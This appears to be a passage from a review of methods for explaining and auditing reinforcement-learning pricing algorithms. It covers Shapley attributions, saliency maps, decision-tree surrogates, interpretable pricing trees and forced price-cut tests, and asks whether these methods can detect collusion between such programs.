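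The firm's own price experiments show how the rival responds. But Stern and Birge (2020), in *Dynamic Learning in Strategic Pricing Games*, point out that varying prices also gives information to competitors, which may make experiments less worthwhile. Firms in concentrated markets may therefore have fewer experiments in their logs.

If the algorithm keeps learning, a long log is less useful because its incidents come from different versions of the policy. A firm that keeps dated copies of its program can at least match each incident to the version that was running. But if the policy changes every few months and useful incidents occur once a month, the firm may never collect enough of them for any one version. It would then have to create incidents by forcing price changes itself.

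## Explanation tools and pricing models built to be readable

A firm can also query its program directly, and several tools turn the outputs into an explanation. In his workshop talk, Calzolari listed two ways to make pricing programs explainable: build them to be transparent, or convert an opaque program into an interpretable one after training. He left open which is better for markets. Either way, the explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the program's prices, which even a convincing explanation may not do.

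### Dividing a price among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a program's output among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the members of a group. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply them to programs that learn by trial and error. The analyst supplies the program, a state, and an assumption about what the program would do if some inputs were unknown. The method returns one number for each input i:

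φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the expected price when only the inputs in C are known. This is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the expected price changes when input i is revealed. The results for all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual price and the price expected with no inputs known.

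Suppose a program has two inputs, the firm's stock and the rival's last price. If the rival charged 1.78, the program charges 1.78 when stock is high and 1.86 when it is low. If the rival charged 1.60, the program charges 1.54 whether stock is high or low. Stock is high half the time, and the rival charges 1.60 in 10% of rounds and 1.78 in the rest, regardless of the firm's stock. The program's average price is then 1.792.

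Now the rival charges 1.60 while stock is high, and the program responds with 1.54. If the analyst reveals the rival's price first, the expected price falls by 0.252, from 1.792 to 1.54. If the analyst reveals the stock first, the expected price falls to 1.756, and revealing the rival's price then lowers it by another 0.216. The Shapley value of the rival's price is the average of the two changes, −0.234. Stock gets the remaining −0.018. These values correctly show that the program is reacting to the rival.

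It fails if the rival has never cut its price. Beechey and colleagues fill in unknown inputs from the states that the program visits in operation. If the rival has always charged 1.78, revealing its price changes nothing, and its Shapley value is zero. A program that ignored the rival altogether would get the same result. The analyst could assume some price cuts instead, but the result then depends on how many. The table shows this for the same program when stock is high and both sellers charge 1.78:

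| Assumed share of rounds in which the rival charges 1.60 | Shapley value of the rival's price | Shapley value of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.040 |
| 10% | +0.026 | −0.038 |
| 50% | +0.130 | −0.030 |

If a rival that never cut its price starts cutting it in 10% of rounds, the explanation changes from the first row to the second, even though the firm's program is the same.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with two self-driving cars that nobody could tell apart by watching them, because both turn right at a junction. One follows only the direction on a road sign, while the other would turn right given either the direction or the distance. The direction gets all the credit for the first car's turn but shares it equally with the distance for the second's.

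Explanations can also mislead when inputs move together. Suppose a program copies the rival's last price and ignores the wholesale cost, but that price and the cost have always moved in step. If the analyst infers unknown inputs from known ones, each gets half the credit, which would mislead a firm that wants to know whether its program follows costs or competitors. Drawing each unknown input independently gives the ignored cost no credit, but the calculation then uses combinations of cost and price that never occur.

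A Shapley value for the price also does not explain the profit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hiding inputs from the policy in one state only and calculating how the expected long-run reward changes. A seller's reward depends on how its rival responds, so the firm would need a model of the rival. Exact calculation also becomes slow, because the number of input sets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million with 20 inputs.

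### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much a network's output changes when each part of its input changes. Researchers have mostly used these maps on programs that play Atari video games. They blur or mask a small part of the screen, record how much the network's scores for the possible actions change, and color that part accordingly. The input to a pricing program is usually a list of numbers, so the map becomes a list of sensitivities, one for each number.

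Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had interpreted these maps. Of the 46 claims they found about what programs were attending to or had learned, only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some interpretations by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim there. But when they moved the gap sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow it.

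In a second game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in different ways hurt the program's play to different degrees, yet the maps stayed much the same. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish explanations.

A map of how a program's price responds to small changes can fail to show a punishment. Suppose a program charges 1.78 unless the rival's last price was below 1.70, in which case it charges 1.54. When the rival charges 1.78, changing the rival's price by 0.01 or 0.05 has no effect, so the program's price appears insensitive to the rival's. But if the rival cut its price to 1.60, the program would lower its own by 0.24. A map of the network's internal scores might show some reaction to the smaller changes, but not what the program would charge after the larger one.

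More recent work has not removed these doubts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that researchers still use saliency maps mainly for exploration, with few systematic measurements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a basic check that randomizes the network's layers one after another to see whether the map changes. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map that stays the same does not depend on what the network learned.

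A stricter test removes the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measures how much the program's performance drops. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this test as common. The test can also fail in a market with stable prices. If the rival never cuts its price, a firm could replace the rival's price with a constant 1.78 in the program's inputs and earn the same profit. The test would then rate the rival's price as unimportant, even for a program that would punish a cut.

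Tests of faithfulness can also rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that these tests differ in which comparisons they make, how they score each one, and how they combine the scores. A firm learns little from a vendor's faithfulness score for a pricing program unless it knows whether the comparisons included price cuts.

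### Imitating the program with a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. It is often a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Was the rival's last price below 1.70?", and assigns an action to each endpoint. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, builds such a tree as follows:

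1. Run the trained network and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Fit a tree to these records, giving more weight to states where a bad action would be costly.
3. Run the tree, and look up what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these states to the records and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the best tree.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes can lead to states the network never visited. For a version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and endpoints) that matched the network's perfect score.

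The weights matter because how often a policy agrees with the best one can be a misleading guide to how much it earns. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one policy chooses the same action as the best policy at every step but one, yet earns nothing. Another policy earns almost as much as the best one despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

Even a good surrogate is a different program from the one it imitates. When Bastani and colleagues checked a surrogate tree that played a simplified version of Pong, they found a starting position from which it could miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw, but they could not tell whether it had others. So a firm that finds a suspicious rule in a surrogate still has to check whether its actual program follows it.

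### How a tree can match 99% of prices and miss every punishment

Researchers usually grade surrogates by fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. The score depends on which states the researchers compare.

Suppose a frozen program in the benchmark market charges 1.54 whenever the rival's last price was below 1.78, and 1.78 otherwise. In a log of 10,000 rounds, 100 follow a price cut by the rival. An analyst fits a decision tree with no questions and one endpoint, "charge 1.78".

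| States compared | Prices the tree matches |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 logged rounds | 99% |
| The 100 rounds that follow a price cut | 0% |
| All 225 possible states, counted once each | 40% |

The tree matches 99% of the logged prices but omits every punishment. Testing it on fresh data would not expose the problem. If the analyst sets aside 2,000 randomly chosen rounds, about 20 will follow a price cut, and the tree will again match about 99%.

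Tree-fitting software could find the missing rule in this log. But analysts often keep trees short by requiring a minimum number of records at each endpoint, and a minimum of 200 would exclude the rule. If the rival had never cut its price, no setting would reveal the rule, because a tree with one endpoint would match every logged price. Similarly, *ReShap* (2026) omits one type of surrogate for two video games because the recorded play contained fewer than two different actions.

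VIPER's extra rounds of data collection may not help either. If a tree always charges 1.78 and the rival does the same, running the tree leads to no new states. VIPER's weights cannot make up for states that are missing from the data.

A firm can avoid this blind spot by querying its program in off-path states and fitting the tree to those responses as well, but the tree may then become too long to read. If a program's responses are as irregular as those that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in Q-tables, the tree could need an endpoint for nearly all 225 states. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that people cannot work through a deep tree produced by VIPER, even though a computer can always list the rules that lead to an action.

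Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report some of the best evidence for surrogates. They trained neural networks to coordinate teams of drones and imitated each network with a decision tree of about 1,800 questions. The trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions on data not used to fit them. Without specially designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, they matched only 78.2%.

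Farooq and Iqbal then used the trees to calculate, for example, how often the drones would collide, and compared the results with simulations of the original networks. The two differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. But the drones started from random positions all over the grid, so the data covered many situations, whereas a pricing log may cover only one or two.

In the *SILVER* study, participants saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and said which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. Such tests measure whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree matches the original program. People could perfectly follow the instruction "always charge 1.78" even if the pricing algorithm did something else.

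The tree in that study also outperformed the network it imitated, so it must have acted differently in some states. This makes it a flawed explanation of the network, although the difference is welcome if the tree is meant to replace it.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn technical output into prose that a manager will read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a decision tree to a program's policy, extracts a description of the program's behavior from the tree, and then has a language model explain that description. If the tree omits the punishments, the language model receives no evidence of them.

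Language models can also write plausible explanations from general knowledge, without relying on the program. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark to detect this. Its questions are about a program that plays an open-world game, and general knowledge is not enough to answer them. In a second set of tests, on medical, credit and criminal-justice data, an explanation counts as faithful if it correctly predicts whether changing an input will raise or lower the model's output, which guessing would get right half the time.

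A firm could test explanations of its pricing program in the same way. It would use the explanation to predict the program's price after a rival's cut, then run a copy of the program to check. The test is especially useful here because a language model could use general knowledge of economics to attribute the same high price to either strong demand or fear of retaliation. A separate problem arises when the language model sets the prices itself and explains its own choices.

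### A readable state that did not keep prices low

Instead of explaining a program afterwards, a firm can restrict what it learns from. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained deep Q-networks in the two-seller benchmark market on a short description of recent prices. Eight rounds of prices from two sellers, with 15 possible prices each, allow 15^16 different histories, or about 6.6 billion billion. Banerjee reduced them to four facts:

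| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The seller's own price | Five levels, from very low to very high |
| The rival's price | The same five levels |
| The rival's latest movement | Sharp drop, mild drop, hold, mild rise or sharp rise |
| How long that movement has lasted | Up to two rounds, three or four rounds, or longer |

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 states. For example, a seller at 1.79 whose rival has just dropped from 1.79 to 1.55 is in the state "own price high, rival's price medium, sharp drop, up to two rounds". The program then chooses one of six prices: four, three or one steps below the rival's current price, equal to it, or one or three steps above it. Each step is about 0.08.

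The sellers still learned to charge high prices, averaging 1.6461 across 100 training runs. This is 11.75% above the competitive price of 1.4729 and 38% of the way from there to the monopoly price. The most common price among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners was higher, at 1.78, but the learning method, the available prices and the state all differ, so readability may not be the reason for the lower prices here.

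A neural network still computes the values behind each choice. It takes one of the 375 states as input and passes it through two layers of 128 units to produce a value for each of the six moves. The network has 65,414 weights and constants, 29 times as many numbers as a Q-table with 375 rows and six columns. With only 375 states, though, a computer can list the network's choice in each one. In a related check, Banerjee fed the networks states in which the rival was holding a high price, and they chose a price cut in 18.4% of cases.

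Readable labels can also hide differences between prices. The "medium" level includes prices of 1.47, 1.55 and 1.63. The lowest is about the competitive price, while the highest is well above it, so someone who reads that both sellers are at "medium" cannot tell whether they are competing.

The six moves also make interpretation harder because they are all relative to the rival's price. A program that always chose "match" would follow every price cut and rise. This would look like punishing cuts and accepting rises, even if the program had learned nothing about rewards and punishments. Banerjee does not assume the state description captures everything relevant, and judges the policy by how it responds to changes in the rival's price.

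A firm can make a pricing system easier to read by leaving the learner even fewer decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system at China Lodging Group, which ran about 2,000 budget hotels. The learner chose only the average discount (10%, 20% or 30%), and a conventional optimizer divided the rooms among sales channels. The state recorded revenue per room in steps of ten percentage points, so managers could read the recommended discounts from a table.

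### Pricing trees that set the price themselves

A decision tree can also set prices itself instead of imitating another program. The fidelity problem then disappears, because the rules that managers read are the ones the firm uses.

Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020), in *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, build such trees by first training an opaque "teacher" model to predict how likely each customer is to buy at each price. A "student" tree then divides the customers into groups and gives each group the price with the highest predicted revenue. To form the groups, the method tries the possible ways to split a group in two and keeps the one that raises predicted revenue the most. One tree for strawberries had eight groups, with a price of $1.49 for low-income families and $2.99 for high-income shoppers who did not rent their homes.

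Calculating the best price for each customer and fitting an ordinary tree to those prices would be simpler, but it can reduce revenue. Suppose one customer will pay up to $2 and another up to $4. An ordinary tree that puts them in the same group would set the price at the average, $3, and only the second customer would buy. Charging both customers either $2 or $4 would bring in $4 in total.

IBM researchers later tested a related method with a major airline. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-week trial in which readable trees set the prices of premium seats. Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. The airline then expanded the system.

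The model in *Learning to Price* (Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) adds up a contribution from each product attribute instead of using trees, so a manager can see how much each attribute adds to the price. In the paper's tests, the model learned nearly optimal prices and adapted quickly to sudden market changes.

These models make the pricing rule readable, but not necessarily the reason for it. Biggs and colleagues' trees still rely on an opaque estimate of demand, and their method does not model how rivals react. Baek and colleagues showed that sellers who leave rivals out of their demand estimates can drift towards monopoly prices. A tree built on such an estimate would show the resulting price clearly, but not that the estimate was wrong.

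### What simplicity costs

Biggs and colleagues compared their trees with the best possible prices in six simulated markets. The trees earned 2% to 7% less on average in five of the markets and 27% less in the sixth. Customers in the sixth market had 20 characteristics, five of which affected their purchases, and trees with at most five levels of questions could not capture those effects well.

Some of this loss comes from errors in the opaque teacher model, not from the tree's simplicity. In one market, the best possible prices earned 3.49 per customer and the teacher's prices earned 3.39. A tree with about five endpoints earned 3.37, which is 0.6% less than the teacher. A tree with about 25 endpoints earned slightly more than the teacher, perhaps because simpler rules are less likely to fit random noise in the data.

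Biggs and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much revenue per customer a suitable tree loses compared with the best possible prices:

loss ≤ 2^(1 − k/d) · L · √d + 2K

Here k is the number of levels in the tree, d is the number of inputs, L measures how sharply revenue can differ between similar customers, and K is the largest error in the demand estimate. The first term is the revenue lost by keeping the tree simple. Halving it takes d more levels, which multiplies the number of endpoints by four with two inputs and by over a million with 20. This is a worst case, and most of the simulated trees did well with far fewer endpoints.

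Performance can also drop suddenly when a tree becomes too small. In Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to score 21 and one with 127 nodes to score 20. With 31 nodes, the tree scored 0. For a simulated running robot, even a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4% lower than the network.

None of these results shows how much a firm would lose by using a simpler policy when rivals respond. The airline trial compared the trees with the airline's existing prices, not with an opaque alternative. In a market where firms coordinate prices, a simpler policy might also earn less because it no longer deters rivals from cutting prices, though customers would benefit from the lower prices.

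### Explaining an opaque model or replacing it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organizations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful quantities.

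Much of the evidence on pricing supports her view. Pricing data usually consist of meaningful quantities, such as stock, cost and rivals' prices, and small trees often earned nearly as much as opaque models. Surrogates are also likely to be wrong in states that rarely or never occur, where errors matter most for detecting coordination.

Firms also have good reasons to keep opaque models. Some markets need more detail than a short tree can hold, as the 27% loss shows. A firm that rents its pricing software may be unable to replace the model inside it. Opaque models can also help to build readable ones. In Biggs and colleagues' simulations, student trees earned more than two kinds of tree built without a teacher. An imperfect explanation can still suggest what to test, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps.

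Readable rules may create a risk if rivals can read them too. Biggs and colleagues note that airlines must file their pricing rules with a company that distributes fares across the travel industry. Competitors can predict how a firm will respond more easily from a short rule than from an opaque one, which could make coordination easier.

Replacing the model with a short pricing tree has a clear advantage for a firm worried about coordination, because an employee can find and delete any rule that punishes a rival's price cut, such as "if the rival charges less than 1.70, charge 1.54". Deleting the rule does not guarantee lower prices, because high prices can last without any threat of punishment.

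## Testing a pricing model by forcing price changes

A firm can find out what follows a price cut by forcing one. In a forced-deviation test, someone makes one program change its price and records how the others respond. This reaches off-path states, which are missing from logs and from explanations fitted to logs. Calvano and colleagues used this test when they could not put their programs' strategies into words, and much of the case for calling learned prices collusive rests on the results.

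### How the test works

With two programs that have finished learning, the procedure is:

1. Freeze both policies, so that the test itself cannot change them.
2. Let the programs set prices until they settle.
3. Override one program for a single round and make it charge less.
4. Hand control back, so that both programs price by their own policies again.
5. Record prices and profits until the market settles.
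6. Repeat with other cuts, from other starting points, and with the other seller making the cut.

The result is the change in the deviating seller's total profit, with later rounds discounted:

G = Σ δᵗ · (profit in round t after the cut − usual profit)

If G is negative, the cut was unprofitable. In the earlier example of a cut from 1.78 to 1.60, the seller gains 0.032 in the first round and loses 0.073 in the next. With δ = 0.95, G is 0.032 − 0.95 × 0.073, or about −0.037.

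### How Q-learners responded to a cut

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on all 1,000 pairs in their main experiment. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the seller that made it. When both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds.

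| Forced price (usual price 1.78) | Deviating seller's own next price | Average change in its total profit | Share of cuts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.56 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

At this discount factor, all future profit is worth 20 rounds of normal profit, so a loss of 3% to 4% means one price cut cost the seller 60% to 80% of a round's normal profit.

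The smallest cut is the most informative. After one seller was forced from 1.78 to 1.74, both dropped to around 1.55, well below the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices drifting mechanically back to their resting point would not fall further first. Ordinary competition does not explain the drop either. By the benchmark formulas, a seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would charge 1.61 against a rival at 1.78 and 1.59 against a rival at 1.74, a difference of about 0.02. The Q-learners moved their prices by 0.24.

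The punishments could have been harsher, since prices stayed above the competitive level. No pair of programs learned to respond to a price cut by charging a low price forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that programs that experiment would soon have triggered such a rule by accident and been stuck at low prices.

Punishment tended to last longer and be harsher with three sellers. But when an extra competitor entered and left at random, punishment was mild and a sizable share of the price cuts were profitable. Competitors often enter and leave real markets, so the 95% figure may not apply there.

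### Price changes that last several rounds

Banerjee tested both price rises and price cuts, holding each change for five rounds. The programs were the deep Q-networks with the readable 375-state description, from 100 training runs. Each type of change had 2,400 test windows. One price step is about 0.079.

| Rival's price change | Program's change by the end | Change by a seller that maximizes only current profit |
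|---|---|---|
| Up two steps | +0.099 | +0.067 |
| Up three steps | +0.066 | +0.098 |
| Down two steps | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| Down three steps | −0.074 | −0.101 |

The last column comes from the benchmark formulas, assuming the rival starts at 1.646, the average price in these runs. The comparison is only rough because the test windows started from various prices.

Banerjee concludes that the programs punish price cuts and go along with rises, but the directions of their responses fit ordinary competition equally well. A seller that isn't trying to punish its rival also lowers its price when the rival does, and here it would have lowered it more than the programs did. A response to a held cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment unless it is clearly larger than the competitive response.

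Banerjee's other test is more persuasive. It starts from a history of high prices and compares two paths, one where both sellers keep their prices high and one where a seller is forced to cut its price by three steps before both programs resume control. The cut was unprofitable in the original market. Banerjee then changed the market so that groups of buyers committed their purchases to a seller that cut its price far enough, which protected that seller from part of the retaliation and made the same cut profitable. Programs trained in this market from the start charged 6.23% above the competitive price, compared with 11.75% in the original market. We would expect this drop if the threat of retaliation had kept prices high, although guaranteed sales also reward price cuts directly.

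### A market with limited stock and a deadline

Airlines sell a fixed number of seats before a departure date, which makes punishment for price cuts harder to sustain. No one can punish a price cut in the last round, so a seller should compete in that round. If both sellers expect this, they have no future high prices to lose by competing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in theory sellers should compete from the start.

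In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025) tested this in a simulated market where two sellers each had 8,800 seats to sell over 20 rounds. They trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks and 100 pairs of PPO programs. Prices still rose above the competitive level. On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly), the Q-networks reached 0.23 and the PPO programs 0.43. The Q-networks gradually raised prices and then undercut each other near the end, so they had learned only part of the theoretical argument.

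When Friedrich and colleagues forced one Q-network to cut its price in round 1 or round 9, its rival barely reacted. The seller that cut its price broke even over the whole selling period, so it had little reason to avoid the cut, and the other lost about 0.2% of its profit. But when the researchers charted how the Q-networks responded to many combinations of prices at several points in the selling period, they found that the networks always lowered their price after a rival's cut. These punishments became stronger near the end of the period.

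A tester who tried one price cut in round 9 could easily conclude that the program hardly punishes cuts. In this market, its response depends on the time left and the remaining stock, so the test has to vary both.

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, learning settings that led to harsher punishments also led to higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. The PPO programs make the link between punishment and high prices less certain, because they reached higher prices than the Q-networks but did not seem to punish strongly.

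### What a price war proves

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute the conclusion that Q-learners learn collusive strategies. They object, among other things, that Calvano and colleagues mostly report averages. An average price path can show a dip and a recovery even if many individual pairs did something else. Den Boer and colleagues recommend defining a punishment precisely and counting the pairs that meet the definition.

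Their main objection is that two programs can produce the expected price war without deterring each other. They show this with a market that has only two prices, high (1.92) and low (1.47). Both sellers normally charge the high price. Seller 1 charges the low price only if it alone charged the low price last round. Seller 2 charges the low price only if seller 1 alone did so. The table shows what happens when each seller in turn has to cut:

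| Seller forced to cut | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | Seller 1 low, seller 2 high | Both low | Both high |
| Seller 2 | Seller 1 high, seller 2 low | Both high | Both high |

In the first row, seller 1 earns less by cutting its price, earning 0.368 and then 0.223 instead of 0.338 twice. This looks like a textbook punishment, but seller 1 never responds to a cut by seller 2, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 9% more in every round. The high price lasts only because seller 2 hasn't learned to do this.

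Den Boer and colleagues are right that the first row alone does not establish mutual deterrence. In this example, testing both sellers shows that deterrence is not mutual, because seller 2's price cut is profitable and goes unpunished. This is a good reason to always test both sellers.

They also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market, where every strategy can be identified. In 41% of pairs, both programs learned win-stay lose-shift, which here means charging the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. Another 2.4% learned to charge the low price forever after a price cut. About 53% ended with at least one seller that could have gained by changing its strategy. Even so, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from mutual deterrence.

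It is unclear how far this applies to a market with 15 prices, and den Boer and colleagues do not claim that most of those pairs fail the test. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds win-stay lose-shift among its most successful Q-learners and reports that Q-learners punish price changes.

Programs may also punish price changes that pose no obvious threat to high prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forced price rises, like forced cuts, lead to aggressive price wars. Some programs settled at outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them. A rule that protects high prices has no obvious need to punish a rival for charging more, because the rival's higher price sends it extra customers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also saw similar price drops after forced rises and cuts. Their results suggest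 that some of the "punishment" is a general reaction to unfamiliar prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices are spurious, because the programs have missed a chance to earn more. They call collusion genuine if programs keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation. To test whether forced price cuts can distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, they used a market with identical products, where a unit costs 1 and buyers pay up to 2, and varied how the programs explored.

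Programs that started with unrealistically high profit estimates, and tried new prices only because the estimate for each price fell after they tried it, ended with high prices even when they had no memory or gave weight only to current profit. Threats of punishment serve no purpose in either case, and forced price cuts drew no punishment. Programs that explored at random priced competitively under the same conditions. When they had memory and gave enough weight to future profit, they earned over 80% of monopoly profits and punished forced cuts.

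This is the best evidence that the test works, because theory already gives the right answer for programs without memory or patience. The memoryless programs are an easy case because they cannot respond to anything. The impatient programs with memory could have responded but did not punish.

The 2023 paper addresses punished price rises but not the two-price counterexample. It argues that the collusion is still genuine because even textbook punishment rules respond to higher prices. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find it "puzzling" that programs would learn this by trial and error.

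A firm can use the test without settling this dispute. If its program reliably cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.54 after a rival cuts to 1.74, the firm knows that the program makes price cuts less attractive to that rival, whatever the reason the program learned to respond this way. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to infer from the price war why prices were high in the first place.

### Retraining one program against a frozen rival

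After a one-round test, the deviating program sets its own price again and may respond badly. In the results above, a program that had just cut its price to 1.74 lowered it again to about 1.55. Some of its loss may therefore come from its own policy rather than the rival's.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained Q-learners that could see only their own past prices, so they could not react to a rival. They still kept prices high, and each learned to punish itself after leaving its usual price. A test that recorded only the rival's response would miss this self-punishment.

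A stricter test lets the deviating seller look for the best possible plan. The tester freezes the rival's policy and retrains the other program against it. In a small market, it is also possible to calculate the answer exactly. If f(s) is the price that the frozen rival charges in state s, the highest total profit available from that state is:

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, f(s)) + δ · V(p, f(s)) ]

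Here p is the seller's own price, π is its profit in that round, and (p, f(s)) is the next state. The benchmark market has 225 such equations, one per state, and a computer can solve them together. V minus what the program earns is the profit it is missing.

Courthoud found that retrained programs learned to exploit their rivals when the original pair had been colluding, but learned no better strategy when the pair had been competing. Courthoud proposes using this difference to detect collusion. The strategies that exploited a rival were usually more complicated than a single price cut.

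It is an odd test for collusion in the economists' sense. If both sellers truly deter each other, neither can gain by changing its strategy, so retraining should find nothing. The combination of price and retraining result is more informative than either alone:

| Prices | Retraining finds a better plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The program has missed a profitable opportunity |
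| High | No | Rivals deter each other, or the retraining was not good enough |
| Competitive | No | Ordinary competition |

Studies of the same market disagree about how much profit the programs are missing. Calvano and colleagues found that both programs were responding optimally to each other in about half of their sessions. The average loss was 0.2%, and it did not exceed 1.2% at any learning setting they tried. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put the available gain at 17.5%. These results are hard to reconcile and point to opposite explanations for the high prices.

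Courthoud considers retraining against frozen rivals infeasible in practice, because it is expensive and requires control of every program in the market. Getting every competitor to keep its policy fixed is much harder than the computing, at least in simple markets. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners trained in seconds, and Friedrich and colleagues' networks trained in less than an hour on a laptop.

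Courthoud therefore also proposes a version that uses only one firm's records. The firm retrains its program on its most recent data, which should reflect how rivals currently behave. This worked in simulations, but the data must include rounds in which someone tried different prices. Otherwise, the retrained program's estimate of how the rival would respond is a guess.

### How many tests are enough

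The benchmark market has 225 possible starting states, and a tester can replace a seller's usual price with any of 14 others. Testing every one-round change by that seller therefore takes 225 × 14 = 3,150 probes. With three firms there are 3,375 states, and testing every such change by each of a firm's two rivals, one at a time, takes 3,375 × 14 × 2 = 94,500 probes.

| Changes covered | Probes |
|---|---|
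| Two firms, one seller deviates for one round | 3,150 |
| Two firms, one seller deviates for up to two rounds | 50,400 |
| Two firms, one seller deviates for up to five rounds | About 171 million |
| Three firms, either rival deviates for one round | 94,500 |
| Three firms, both rivals deviate at once for one round | 661,500 |

For frozen programs that remember only one round, many of these probes are redundant. Once the tester stops forcing prices, all later prices depend on the last pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs. A computer can trace the prices that follow each pair and combine the results. This shortcut fails if the programs remember more than one round, or if the tester doesn't know what they remember.

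The airline market is already far too large to test completely. Its 225 price pairs, 20 rounds and 8,801 possible stock levels for each seller give about 350 billion combinations, although many would never occur. A tester can instead draw n situations at random. If the program punishes a price cut in none of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it does so in at most about 3/n of the situations sampled from. With 3,000 tests the limit is 0.1%, so the program could still punish a cut in about 350 million of the 350 billion combinations.

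The guarantee also depends on how the tester samples situations. Sampling from past operation would mostly produce familiar situations, while sampling evenly from all combinations would produce many unrealistic ones. Small cuts near the usual price deserve extra attention because a strong response to them is hard to explain as ordinary competition.

### Testing without the rival's program

Researchers can run these tests because they have both programs. A firm can query a frozen copy of its own program, but to learn what happens after that program's first response, it must simulate the rival or experiment in the real market.

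| Method | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query a copy of the firm's program | Its next price after any rival price | Very low | Leaves out the rival's response |
| Simulate the rival | Prices over many rounds, after any change | Building and checking a model of demand and the rival | The real rival may behave differently |
| Change the firm's live price | The actual rival's response | Lost profit and waiting time | Covers few situations, and other events can affect prices |

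A firm can test thousands of forced price changes in a simulator without affecting customers, but a realistic rival is hard to build. Because coordination depends heavily on which programs learned together, a firm that tests its program against a separately trained rival might see competitive prices even if its program and the real rival keep prices high. Training a new pair in the simulator doesn't solve this, because the new programs may learn a different strategy from the one the firm is using.

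The type of rival matters too. In simulations by den Boer and colleagues with very patient sellers, a Q-learner's profit, including the learning period, was 49% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level against another Q-learner, but only 26% against Exp3. The simulator also needs an accurate model of demand, and they point out that a firm can learn its customers' preferences only by selling to them. If the firm's demand estimate is wrong, the simulation may give the wrong result about whether a price cut is profitable.

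A live experiment avoids these modeling errors because it uses the real rival and real customers. The firm overrides its program, cuts its price for one round, and observes how the rival responds. The experiment does not show how the firm's program responds to a cut by the rival, so the firm still needs the copy of its program to test that.

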